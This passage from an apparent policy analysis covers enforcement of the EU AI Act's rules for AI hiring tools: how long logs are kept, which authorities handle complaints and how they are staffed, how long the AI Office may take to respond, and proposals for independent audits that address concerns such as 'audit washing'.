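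The disadvantage is an extra step with no fixed time limit. Suppose an employer rejects an applicant on 10 January 2028. She receives an explanation in March and goes to the equality body in April. The body studies her case and asks the market surveillance authority for documents in late May, and the authority contacts the employer in June. From 10 July, the employer may be allowed to delete the log of her ranking, even though nobody has been especially slow. If national law allows it, the equality body should write to the employer in April asking it to keep the records.

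Documents may not be enough even if they arrive on time, because an employer that never compared results for men and women has no comparison to hand over. In that case, the rights body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of the system. The test could show whether a woman's name or a career break lowers a candidate's ranking, but not whether recruiters read the rejected CVs.

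A single case of this kind can fall under the AI Act, data protection law and the equality directives, sometimes with a different authority for each. WIDE+ (2025), a European women's rights network, reported on a panel about AI in hiring that discussed the difficulties this creates for equality bodies, and called for measures where the three sets of rules overlap.

### Which authorities will be ready

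Each EU country must name at least one market surveillance authority for the AI Act. Some give the job to a new body, as Spain did with its AI agency, AESIA. Financial supervisors generally oversee AI that banks and insurers use in their financial services, and data protection authorities usually oversee AI in policing and migration.

Delays in setting up these authorities were one reason the high-risk rules were postponed, and staffing could be the next problem. The Act requires each authority to have enough permanent staff with expertise in AI, data protection and fundamental rights, but doesn't specify a number. The Digital Omnibus uses similar language about staffing at the AI Office.

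If an authority receives 1,000 complaints a year and spends two working days on each, it needs about nine full-time employees for complaints alone. It would need more to inspect companies that nobody has complained about, and New York's experience suggests that those inspections are necessary.

Countries must report to the Commission every two years on their authorities' money and staff, and assess whether these are adequate. The next reports are due in August 2027, four months before the rules for hiring tools start. If the resources are inadequate, that leaves hardly enough time to recruit and train people.

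The AI Office could also delay action. If a national authority asks it to act on a system the Office supervises, the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. In that time, the employer in the CV example would process about 2,900 more applications. The suspension rule still applies to the employer, but only if someone there has reason to think the system poses a risk.

### The case for independent audits

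Providers of hiring tools can assess their own systems before launch, and they analyse their own monitoring data afterwards. An independent auditor would have less reason to overlook a problem. The New York review supports this, since a second group of officials found 17 potential problems where the first had found one. An auditor who works for several providers could also compare their products, which no single provider can do.

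In the same city, the employer hires the auditor, so an auditor who finds too many problems may lose customers. Gerchick and colleagues describe concerns about "audit washing", in which a company uses a superficial audit to make a product look fair, and about auditors who choose the data that give the best result. Some audits used test data rather than data from real applicants. Some employers or auditors posted each new report at the same web address as the last, so the earlier results disappeared.

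Some of these problems are easy to fix. Gerchick and colleagues recommend collecting audits in one place, in a standard format, and preserving old reports. An authority could also assign the auditor and collect the fee from the provider, so the auditor would not depend on the provider for its next contract.

Cost is a more serious objection, especially for providers with few customers. A yearly audit of real outcomes would probably cost more than €7,500, the upper end of the Commission's estimate for verification, because the auditor has to get data from employers and check it.

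Auditing the software once would be cheaper than auditing every employer that uses it. If 500 employers each paid €7,500 for an audit, as a New York-style law might require, the total would be €3.75 million. One audit of the provider, using pooled totals from its customers, could find most faults in the software for a small fraction of that. But it would miss employers that skip reviews or rank senior candidates, so the auditor should also visit perhaps ten randomly chosen customers at short notice.

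Before making audits compulsory, the Commission should find out whether auditors agree. It could have two auditors separately examine the same 30 hiring tools, with access to the same records. If they found serious problems in mostly the same tools, authorities could rely on their reports. If one auditor failed ten tools and the other failed ten different ones, companies would be paying for results that depended mainly on which auditor they got.
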